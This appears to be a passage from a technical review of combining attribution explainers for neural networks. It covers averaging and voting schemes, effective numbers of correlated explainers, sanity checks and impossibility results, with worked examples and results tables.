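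$$W_k = \ln\frac{\psi_k}{1 - \psi_k} + \ln\frac{\eta_k}{1 - \eta_k}$$

An explainer that guesses, with both probabilities at 0.5, gets a weight of 0, while one with both at 0.9 gets 4.4. Because σ is always increasing, it does not change the order of the pixels. On tests that use only that order, the machine is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum with weights learned from agreement.

Real attribution scores are continuous rather than yes-or-no ratings. *AGORA* (2026), another study of language-model judges, shows that Dawid–Skene is the wrong model when the hidden quality is continuous. Dawid–Skene then keeps some error no matter how much data it has, so it will not always beat a plain average.

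Borisov and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small colour photographs, using seven explainers and the original image as an eighth map.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | **0.80** | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Plain average | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Boltzmann machine, compared with the average | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Boltzmann machine, chosen by test score | 0.77 | **0.18** |

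The machine clearly beat the plain average on deletion but was slightly worse on insertion. Both versions in the table use information from outside the machine to decide whether it has swapped important and unimportant pixels. One compares the machine's highest- and lowest-ranked pixels with those of the average map. The other tries both orders and keeps whichever scores better on the test, which gives it an advantage on that test.

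Borisov and colleagues also added 15 maps of random noise to five real ones, and the machine's maps looked sharper than the averaged maps. The method handles this kind of error best, because random maps are independent of one another and should get weights near zero. Several explainers that make the same mistake would be a harder test. Shaham and colleagues add more hidden layers to deal with dependent raters, but Borisov and colleagues use only one hidden unit.

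Mahlau and Nolde could not reproduce the machine's advantage on deletion, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.0301 on ImageNet, against 0.0296 for the plain average, and 0.0744 on traffic signs, against 0.0667. On insertion, where higher scores are better, it also did worse on traffic signs, at 0.631 against 0.674. It beat the average on ImageNet insertion, by 0.3827 to 0.3808, but they had tuned it on that dataset. They had great difficulty finding good training settings, and those chosen for ImageNet did not work well on traffic signs. Their explainers and datasets differed from the original ones, so the rerun does not show that the first result was wrong. It suggests that the method needs careful tuning for each new problem, which requires some measure of success besides agreement.

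### Tuning weights on known disease genes

Evidence from outside the model can provide such a measure. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue using gene activity and a map of which proteins interact. They ran four explainers on it: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and GNNExplainer, which looks for a small part of the input that preserves the prediction.

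They then checked how highly each explainer ranked four genes with established roles in cancer. They ranked genes by a "hub score", which compares the attribution of a gene's near neighbours in the protein network with that of more distant genes, rather than by each gene's own attribution score. Their first consensus gave Integrated Gradients and plain gradients equal weight and LRP half as much. After searching over possible weights, they settled on 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, 0.31 for plain gradients and zero for the other two. The table shows each gene's rank among about 11,000.

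| Gene | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradients | LRP | First consensus | Tuned consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 79 | 1,176 | 1,253 | **5** | **5** |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 3,007 | 5,479 | 149 | **72** |
| ESR1 | **20** | 2,899 | 1,136 | 70 | 70 |
| MYC | **27** | 4,263 | 3,291 | 151 | 54 |

The tuned consensus ranked all four genes in the top 72, whereas Integrated Gradients alone ranked BRCA1 900th. But the consensus ranked ESR1 and MYC lower than Integrated Gradients did, so it improved the ranks of only two of the four genes.

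The result is also less independent than it looks, because Higgins and colleagues designed the hub score after seeing how attribution spreads around these same four genes. They do not report how tuning affects any other genes, and a good fit is not surprising with only four genes and four adjustable weights. A stronger test would tune the weights on some known cancer genes and then check the ranks of others.

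Well-connected genes may also have an advantage. Higgins and colleagues argue that the consensus reduces this bias, because a straight-line fit on the number of connections explains 2% of the variation in its hub scores, compared with 20% for Integrated Gradients. But the rank correlation between hub scores and the number of connections was 0.79 for the tuned consensus and 0.72 for Integrated Gradients. The rank correlation is more relevant because the purpose is to rank genes, and it suggests that the bias got slightly worse.

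The evidence also includes each method's top 100 genes. Many of the tuned consensus's were from signalling pathways involved in breast cancer, while those from Integrated Gradients were mostly involved in making proteins. The consensus list may well be more useful to a biologist looking for new candidate genes. That does not make it more faithful to the network, which might distinguish tumours by how actively their cells make proteins. In fact, Integrated Gradients gave all four cancer genes an attribution of zero, and they ranked highly only because of their neighbours.

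Higgins and colleagues also tested the individual explainers on small artificial networks where they knew which nodes determined the answer. LRP did about as well as Integrated Gradients. When the signal came from a connected group of nodes, for example, both placed about 72% of their attribution on the correct nodes, compared with 46% for plain gradients. Weights based on these results would have favoured LRP over plain gradients, whereas the weights tuned on cancer genes left LRP out. They suggest that LRP may have duplicated Integrated Gradients. They did not test the consensus on the artificial networks, which could have shown whether leaving out LRP made the combined map more accurate.

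## When a combined map is closer to the truth than its members

A consensus map can be more accurate than every explainer in its pool, or less accurate than most of them. The outcome depends on how large the explainers' errors are and whether those errors point in the same direction. Rieger and Hansen show this with a short calculation, which assumes that a true explanation exists and that its scores are on the same scale as the explainers' scores.

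### The error of an average

Let *T* be the true map for an image, *A*ₖ the map from explainer *k*, and *C* the plain average of all *K* maps. The squared error of a map is its squared difference from *T*, added up over all pixels. Each explainer's error has two parts, its difference from the average and the average's difference from the truth:

$$A_k - T = (A_k - C) + (C - T)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(*A*ₖ − *C*)·(*C* − *T*). The maps' differences from their own average add up to zero, so the cross term disappears when we average over the explainers. What remains is

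$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert A_k - T\rVert^2 = \lVert C - T\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert A_k - C\rVert^2$$

The members' average error equals the error of the average map plus the spread between the members. Since the spread cannot be negative, the average map's error is never larger than the members' average error, and it is smaller unless all the maps are identical. This is the improvement theorem of Decker and colleagues, with equal weights and the true map as the target.

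Suppose the true score of one pixel is 1.0, and three explainers score it 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.25, which average 0.15. The average score is 1.1, with a squared error of only 0.01. The difference between the two errors, 0.14, is the variance of the three scores around their average.

| Scores for a pixel with a true score of 1.0 | Members' average error | Error of the average | Spread | Best member's error |
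|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1.6, 2.2, 2.5 | 1.35 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.6, 1.2, 1.5, 3.0 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

In the top row, the average beats the best explainer because one score is too low and the others are too high. In the middle row, all three explainers share an additional error that raises each score by 1. The average keeps this error, because averaging removes only the part of the error on which the explainers differ. It is still better than the typical explainer, but its error is now more than three times that of the best one.

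By the same formula, the combined map beats its best member exactly when the spread is larger than the gap between the members' average error and the best member's error. That gap is 0.11 in the top row, less than the spread of 0.14, and 0.99 in the middle row.

Without a true map, only the spread can be calculated. The spread sets a lower limit on the members' average error, so explainers that disagree widely cannot all be accurate. But it sets no upper limit. The top two rows have the same spread, although the averaged map is almost right in one and badly wrong in the other.

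Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace this formula to Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 work on combining predictions. They warn that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all combinations work, when it holds only for squared error and an arithmetic mean. Tan judged maps by rank correlation, which has no such guarantee. If one map ranks the pixels correctly with small gaps between the scores, and another reverses the order with large gaps, their average has the reversed order. Its rank correlation with the truth is −1, whereas the two members' correlations average 0.

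Wood and colleagues also argue against making a pool as diverse as possible, since diversity helps only if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much. The bottom row of the table adds a fourth explainer with a score of 3.0. The spread rises from 0.14 to 0.78, but the average becomes less accurate than three of its four members.

### Rieger and Hansen's results

Rieger and Hansen tested the plain average on five ImageNet networks. They averaged maps from plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, after rescaling each map to sum to 1. They scored the maps with an ablation test, in which higher scores are better, that divides the picture into about 300 regions and replaces the highest-ranked regions first.

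| Network | Mean score of the five explainers | Best explainer | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 76.5 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 |
| ResNet101 | 76.9 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | 77.9 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 |
| VGG19 | 83.1 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 |
| Xception | 73.8 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 |

The average beat its members' mean score by about 3 to 4 points on every network. Its lead over the best member varied more, from 3.3 points on ResNet101 to zero on ResNet50, where it tied with Guided Backpropagation. On ResNet50, only the version that divides by the spread beat every individual method, by 0.1 points, although Rieger and Hansen state that their combined maps do so in all cases.

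The average is still more useful than these leads suggest, because the best explainer varies between networks. Someone who chose Guided Backpropagation for its result on ResNet50 would have had the worst of the five explainers on Inception.

The formula doesn't predict these results, because an ablation score is not a squared distance from a true map. On ResNet101, Rieger and Hansen also averaged every pair of explainers, and each combination scored better than its two members did on average. They take this as confirmation of the theory, but a map could score better on the ablation test without being closer to the truth.

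Averaging helped less on handwritten digits, the kind of data Tan later built the hybrid explainer for. When Rieger and Hansen measured faithfulness correlation, the average and Guided Backpropagation did best, so averaging was not clearly better than the best single method. They suggest that explainers have less uncertainty on easy tasks, so averaging has less to remove. They also caution that the test is less reliable on digits because painting a pixel black can itself add information.

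Averaging fewer explainers sometimes worked better. Rieger and Hansen compared the maps for 90 photographs with the regions people had marked as important, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps of the same shape. On ResNet101, ResNet50 and VGG19, the average of all five explainers scored 0.63, 0.66 and 0.64, while the average of only the two best, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, scored 0.69, 0.70 and 0.65. Agreement with human markings measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, but the pattern fits the formula, because weak explainers can increase the average error by more than they increase the spread.

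In their other experiments, Rieger and Hansen used pictures manipulated almost invisibly so that the network's prediction stayed the same but an explainer returned a misleading map. Manipulations aimed at one explainer had much less effect on others. An average of three explainers, when targeted, changed less than any single explainer did when it was the target. This is a practical reason to combine explainers if someone might want to hide what a model relies on, but resistance to manipulation, like low sensitivity, is not evidence of accuracy.

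### How many explainers a pool is worth

A pool of similar explainers may be worth little more than one of them. Suppose every explainer's error at a pixel averages zero over many images and has variance σ², and any two explainers' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of *K* errors consists of *K* variances of σ² and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *K*² gives the variance of the average error:

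$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses this formula for panels of automated judges and credits the idea behind it to Kish (1965). The effective number, *K*eff, is the number of independent explainers that would reduce the variance by the same amount.

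| Error correlation | 5 explainers | 17 explainers | Unlimited explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 17.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of Tan's 17 explainers were independent, averaging would reduce the variance to 6% of a single explainer's. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance would fall only to 62%, making the 17 equivalent to about 1.6 independent explainers. Adding more explainers with the same correlation would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula also leaves out any error that doesn't average to zero, such as the shared error of 1 in the pixel example, which would add to the total error.

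The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration. The correlation between explainers' errors is unknown for real networks, because measuring it requires the true map. Error correlation can be measured for language models that judge text, because people have labelled the correct answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten such judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from different companies, the correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

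A higher effective number does not always mean better answers. In the same study, a mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models were right 93.3% of the time because they made fewer errors to begin with. When the study concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the average correlation across the panel could also fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

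### The weights in Tan's pool

Weighting can reduce the effective number further if it favours explainers that resemble one another. Tan did not publish the hybrid explainer's weights, but if they were proportional to the entropy-based scores on the fully connected network, LRP and DeepLIFT would account for 74% of the total. One version of LRP, α1β0, would account for 13%, more than plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Deep Taylor decomposition combined.

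Tan scored nine versions of Integrated Gradients, each with a different baseline. Counting all nine instead of one would lower the combined share of the weight held by LRP and DeepLIFT to 61%. The weights therefore depend on which near-copies are in the pool, even if no explainer's score changes.

For unequal weights *w*ₖ, the effective number is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k \sum_l w_k w_l\,\rho_{kl}}$$

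As an extreme case, suppose that all eight versions of LRP and DeepLIFT share the same error, and that the other seven explainers with published scores have independent errors. A plain average of the 15 would be equivalent to averaging 3.2 independent explainers, but the score-based weights would reduce this to 1.8. The reduction might be worthwhile if the higher-scoring explainers were more accurate. Otherwise, the weighting would mainly strengthen the error shared by LRP and DeepLIFT.

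That grouping is too simple, because explainers can behave alike despite having different names, and versions of the same method can differ. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that gradient multiplied by input, LRP-ε (a version of LRP) and DeepLIFT with a zero reference input give the same map if the network uses only ReLUs and has no biases (constants added to a unit's input). Tan's networks do have biases, and the scores of these methods differ, so their maps were not identical, though they may still have had much in common.

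### Explainers that fail together

Adebayo and colleagues tested which methods' maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output. The network could no longer classify pictures, so a map that explained its behaviour should have changed. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also barely changed.

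Part of that result came from a software bug. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that the bug had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. After the fix, the maps still stayed the same when the last layer was random. This remains a serious fault, because the last layer makes the final choice between categories.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input changed, mainly in the signs of their scores, but still clearly showed the digit. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, or by their distance from a baseline, so the shape of the digit appears in the map whatever the network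 has learned. An average of such maps would also show the digit, and readers could easily mistake its clear outline for agreement among the methods about the network.

Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in a wider group of methods, including Deep Taylor decomposition and the α1β0 and α2β1 versions of LRP. Several of these pass only positive relevance from layer to layer. To see why this is a problem, suppose each layer has two units, and every unit passes two-thirds of its relevance to the matching unit below and one-third to the other.

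| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the output | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After one layer | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| After two layers | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| After three layers | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

The two categories start with opposite relevance but end up with almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that this generally happens with a long product of non-negative matrices, because the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. The last layer can then change only the map's overall scale, which normalising removes. On the network VGG-16, LRP-α1β0 gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture containing both animals.

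DeepLIFT and the basic rule LRP-0 did not have this fault. Both let positive and negative relevance interact, which keeps the maps for different categories distinct. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because standard test pictures usually contain one object, so a map that ignores the category still looks right. The same applies to pictures of single digits.

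Researchers disagree about what the randomisation tests prove. Binder and colleagues point out that a map of pure noise does extremely well, because it changes completely whenever the weights change. They also argue that a correct map should sometimes stay similar, because a patch of grass that the lower layers do not respond to is irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. In their occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the results depend on the task. In its tests on pictures with several objects, Guided Backpropagation correctly highlighted the object that determined the label.

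These are good reasons not to rank explainers by randomisation tests alone. They are less convincing as a response to the cat and dog result, where the network stayed the same and only the category changed. Some overlap between the maps would be reasonable, since both categories depend on the same lower layers, but nearly identical maps cannot show why the network prefers one animal to the other.

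Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for why Guided Backpropagation, Deep Taylor decomposition and LRP-α1β0 can do well on occlusion tests even though their maps change little when the weights are random. They show that all three methods remove certain negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the map resemble the input. In the simplest case, a random network with one very large hidden layer, the map is approximately the input image. They conclude that these methods show which input information the network uses, rather than scoring each pixel's effect.

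This matters for a consensus whichever side is right about faithfulness, because both sides find that these methods behave alike. Ablation weights could also favour what the methods have in common. LRP-α1β0 scored highest of all the explainers on Tan's fully connected network, but ranked below most of them on Tan's convolutional network.

The 15 explainers can therefore be grouped by behaviour instead of by name. With weights proportional to the scores on the fully connected network, Guided Backpropagation (with and without SmoothGrad), Deep Taylor decomposition and the two LRP-αβ versions would get 33% of the total weight. The methods related to gradient multiplied by input, including LRP-0, LRP-ε and DeepLIFT, would get 39%. If each group shared a single error and the other five explainers were independent, the pool would be equivalent to about 3.6 independent explainers, which is twice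 the 1.8 from the grouping by name but still far below 15. Removing near-duplicate maps before combining the rest would reduce the double counting, but it would not remove errors shared by maps that look different.

### Voting on ranks

Averages also depend on the scale of the maps, which voting methods avoid by using only the order of the pixels or regions. Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), tested four such methods:

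- Borda count gives each region points for its position in every ranking and adds them up.
- Kemeny–Young looks for the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences in the rankings.
- Schulze compares regions in head-to-head votes, and uses chains of these results to settle cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
- Reciprocal rank fusion adds up 1/(*c* + rank) over the rankings, where *c* is a constant that controls how much the top places count.

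The voting methods can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose three explainers rank the parts of the butterfly photograph as wing, leaf, antenna, and two rank them as leaf, antenna, wing. Borda, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, scores the leaf 7 and the wing 6. Kemeny–Young and Schulze put the wing first because it beats each of the other parts by three votes to two. Reciprocal rank fusion puts the leaf first if *c* is 60, a common choice, but the wing first if *c* is 0. Choosing a voting method therefore also means deciding how much a strong minority should count.

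The theory behind these methods makes two assumptions. One is that the rankings are independent. The other is a noise model, in which each observed ranking π is a distorted copy of a true ranking π\*, and larger distortions are less likely:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)\big)$$

Here *d* measures the distance between two rankings, and γ controls how quickly the probability falls. If γ is 1, each extra unit of distance makes a particular ranking 63% less likely. When the assumptions hold, combining the rankings is a principled way to estimate the true one.

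Xu and colleagues applied ten explainers to ImageNet photographs and three sets of medical images. They divided each picture into 14-by-14-pixel patches and used each explainer to rank the patches. They combined the rankings from all ten explainers, then from only as many of the top explainers as needed to satisfy the noise model.

They scored each ranking by masking its top 20 patches with the dataset's average colour. Their fidelity score measures the effect on accuracy, and their consistency score measures the effect on the network's predictions. The text defines these scores as a drop in accuracy and a share of changed predictions, both of which should be large for a good ranking. But the table of results marks lower values as better, so the scores presumably record what survives the masking. These are the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet:

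| Ranking | Fidelity (lower is better) | Consistency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explainer | 0.34 | **0.34** |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Borda, all / filtered | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.37 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all / filtered | 0.37 / **0.30** | 0.45 / 0.37 |
| Schulze, all / filtered | 0.39 / 0.31 | 0.47 / 0.37 |
| Kemeny–Young, all / filtered | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.42 / 0.43 |

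None of the methods beat the best single explainer on either measure when they used the whole pool. This confirms that averaging is not guaranteed to beat the best member, although the plain average beat or equalled it on every network in Rieger and Hansen's results. After filtering, all four voting methods beat the best explainer on fidelity (0.30 to 0.32 against 0.34, where lower is better) but still lost to it on consistency (0.37 to 0.43 against 0.34, where lower is also better). On photographs of skin conditions, the filtered rankings beat the best explainer on both measures.

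Xu and colleagues conclude that combining explanations works when they fit the noise model. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because filtering also makes the pool smaller and may remove weak explainers. The paper doesn't specify how it identifies the top explainers. If it used fidelity, we would expect fidelity to improve somewhat whether or not the noise model held. The table also has no plain average of the filtered explainers, which would show how much of the gain came from filtering and how much from voting.

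They also tested whether independence mattered by training separate networks on non-overlapping parts of a dataset, explaining each network with different methods, and combining the explanations. The results were about the same as when all the networks learned from the same data, though the paper does not give detailed figures.

This is consistent with the effective-number calculation, because the experiment made the networks more independent but not the explainers. Two methods that both tend to reproduce the object's outline will do so on any network, whatever its training data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of a single model are never independent, since they all come from that model. Their measures also depend on masking, so they might miss an error that the methods share.

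The filter can also miss an error that all the explainers share. Checking the noise model requires the true ranking, which is unknown, so Xu and colleagues use the combined ranking in its place. For each image, they measure how far each explainer's ranking is from the combined one, then test whether these distances have the expected distribution. Suppose all the explainers wrongly move the leaf from last place to first. The combined ranking makes the same mistake, and the distances can stay the same, so the pool could pass the test just as easily as one that ranked the leaf correctly.

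## Whether the methods estimate the same thing

The error formula for averages and the noise model behind the voting methods both assume that every explainer estimates the same thing, which is often false in a pool that mixes families of methods. If ten people measure the length of a table, their errors partly cancel, and the average comes close to the true length. But if five of them measure the width instead, the average is neither the length nor the width, and asking more people does not help.

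### Three correct answers for one function

Suppose a model's output is

$$F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 x_2 + 2x_3$$

At the input (1, 6, 2) the output is 10, and at the baseline (0, 0, 0) it is 0. Three common methods give these scores:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 1 | 2 | Rate of change for a very small change in the feature |
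| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 4 | Fall in output when the feature alone goes to zero |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 4 | Share of the total change of 10 |

All three rows are correct. Raising feature 1 from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 10 to 10.6, a rate of 6. Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the output from 10 to 4, a drop of 6. For the Shapley value, feature 1 contributes nothing if it is added before feature 2 and 6 if it is added after, so its average contribution is 3. But the gradient ranks feature 1 first, occlusion ties features 1 and 2, and the Shapley value ranks feature 3 first.

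Rescaling each row to add up to 1 and averaging the rows gives (0.45, 0.26, 0.29). These numbers are not rates of change, effects of removal or shares of the output, so it is unclear what would make them correct.

They also depend on the units. If we record feature 2 in units a hundred times larger, its value becomes 0.06 and the formula becomes 100*x*₁*x*₂ + 2*x*₃. The model's outputs don't change, and neither do the scores from occlusion and the Shapley value. But the gradient for feature 2 rises from 1 to 100, which moves feature 2 from last place in the average to first. Pixels share a unit, so this is mainly a problem for tabular data.

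### When disagreement is informative

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical taxonomy from July 2026, traces differences like these to five choices: the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, the rule for passing relevance back through a network, and the value function. The value function specifies what the output would be if only some features were present.

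Even two versions of the same method can differ in their value function. Suppose a table records a patient's temperature in two identical columns, and a model outputs the first column. The patient is one degree above the baseline. One version of the Shapley value replaces a missing column with its baseline value. It gives the first column a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the model ignores the second. Another version estimates a missing column from the remaining data. Either column is then enough to determine the temperature, so each scores 0.5. The first version measures how much the model uses each column, while the second measures how much each column helps predict the output. Averaging their scores gives 0.75 and 0.25, which measure neither quantity.

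According to the taxonomy, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Its recommended first step, before treating a disagreement as real, is to check that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature, such as pixels or regions. The next steps are to compare their value functions and baselines, and to measure each method's approximation error against a longer run. On this view, the low correlations that Krishna and colleagues found between some explainers do not show that any of them was wrong.

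Repeated runs of KernelSHAP with the same settings would pass these checks, but the hybrid explainer's mixed pool of methods would not. The KernelSHAP runs estimate the same Shapley values from different random samples, so averaging them reduces the error, though one longer run would do the same.

Averaging can also discard informative disagreement. In the three-feature function, occlusion and the Shapley value use the same output, baseline and value function. The occlusion scores add up to 16, which is 6 more than the total change in output, because occlusion counts the joint effect of features 1 and 2 once for each of them. Comparing the two maps reveals this interaction. Their average, (4.5, 4.5, 4), looks like the map of a model whose three features contribute about equally and independently.

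### Scores that leave the model's behaviour open

A correct score may still fail to answer the question a user has in mind. Consider two models with a single feature:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both *f* and *g* output 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 1. Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the total change in output among the features. Here the only feature gets the whole change, so both methods give it a score of 1 for both models. But at the input, a small increase in *x* raises *f* and lowers *g*. The gradients, 1 and −1, show this difference, while someone who sees only the scores can't tell which way the output will move.

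In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, if the model comes from a moderately rich class such as neural networks. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. These methods may still work in particular cases, but their mathematical properties alone can't guarantee it.

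Averaging doesn't remove the problem, because with a shared baseline and fixed weights that add up to 1, a weighted average of complete and linear methods is also complete and linear, so the theorem still applies. Weights taken from an ablation test vary with the model, so the average may no longer be linear. This makes no difference in the one-feature example, because every complete method gives a score of 1, and so does every weighted average of them. Adding gradients to the pool would distinguish *f* from *g*, but it would also mix rates of change with shares of the output.

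Later work sometimes misstates the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The theorem itself is more damaging for a consensus, because it would hold even if all the methods agreed.

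Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely before choosing a method. In the one-feature example, the task is to predict the effect of a small increase, which can be done without an explainer by running the models at 1.01. This gives about 1.01 for *f* and 0.99 for *g*.

### A model that no single map describes

Unlike the questions so far, some reasonable questions have no correct map. Suppose a classifier's butterfly score is the sum of two parts: 0.9 if at least one wing is visible (the left is feature 1, the right is feature 2) and 0.1 if the leaf is visible (feature 3). With everything visible, the score is 1.0. We want a map whose scores, added up over any set of removed features, rank the removals by how much they lower the butterfly score.

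| Removed | Fall in output | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of occlusion scores | Average of the two sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right wing | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Leaf | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Both wings | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Left wing and leaf | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.325 |

The Shapley values correctly rank losing both wings as worse than losing the left wing and the leaf, but they wrongly rank losing the right wing as worse than losing the leaf. Occlusion gets the first comparison wrong and the second right. The average makes the same mistake as the Shapley values.

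No other map can do better. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be any map's scores for the left wing, the right wing and the leaf. Removing the leaf alone does more damage than removing the right wing alone, so the map needs *a*₃ > *a*₂. Removing both wings does more damage than removing the left wing and the leaf, so it also needs *a*₁ + *a*₂ > *a*₁ + *a*₃, which means *a*₂ > *a*₃ and contradicts the first requirement. A weighted average of maps is also a list of three scores, so it faces the same contradiction whichever maps and weights are used.

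The model is simple, but it is hard to represent in an attribution map because the importance of the right wing depends on whether the left wing is present, and the map gives each feature only one score.

If ranking every removal is too much to ask of a consensus map, we could choose a narrower target, such as the Shapley value. The correct map is then (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Pooling explainers would be useful only if computing the target directly takes too much computation, as it does for exact Shapley values on a photograph with 50,176 pixels. Even then, the weights should reflect how well each explainer predicts Shapley values on smaller problems where we can check them, not how well it does on an ablation test, which measures something else.

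### Comparing maps instead of merging them

Some researchers welcome disagreement because they see the methods as complementary views of a model. The three-feature function supports their position, since its gradient, occlusion and Shapley maps together show where the output is most sensitive and which features interact. The average of the maps shows neither.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, partly agree with this view, but argue that complementary maps still have to lead to a decision. They trained three networks to recognise lung diseases in chest X-rays, first adjusting only the final layers and then fine-tuning the earlier ones too. Using two methods related to Grad-CAM, they compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning on 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.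 They measured overlap as the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | **0.403** | **0.506** |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations by overlap with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 has the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Averaging the two overlap scores would put InceptionV3 first, at 0.71 against 0.69, and hide how much its result depends on the explainer. Elangovan and Ting therefore want researchers to validate a claim with several methods rather than merge the results afterwards, and to say so if the claim holds for only one method. They also recommend DenseNet201 over the other two networks when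 explanations matter, because its overlap barely changes between explainers.

The evidence supports reporting methods separately more strongly than it supports DenseNet201. Elangovan and Ting also report correlation, and by that measure ResNet50V2 ranks first with both explainers, although they describe its explanations as unstable. The choice of measure therefore matters at least as much as the choice of explainer.

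Validation also requires the methods to measure comparable things. The three maps of *x*₁*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ would fail a test of agreement even though each is correct.

### Consensus across models

Another way to build a consensus is to keep the explainer fixed and vary the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, formed committees of 81 networks for ImageNet photographs and 85 for photographs of birds. For each image, they applied LIME to every network and averaged the maps, then did the same separately with SmoothGrad. With LIME, if *L*ⱼₖ is the score of region *k* for network *j* and *m* is the number of networks, the consensus is

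$$c_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{L_{jk}^2}{\lVert L_j\rVert}$$

Squaring removes the signs of the scores.

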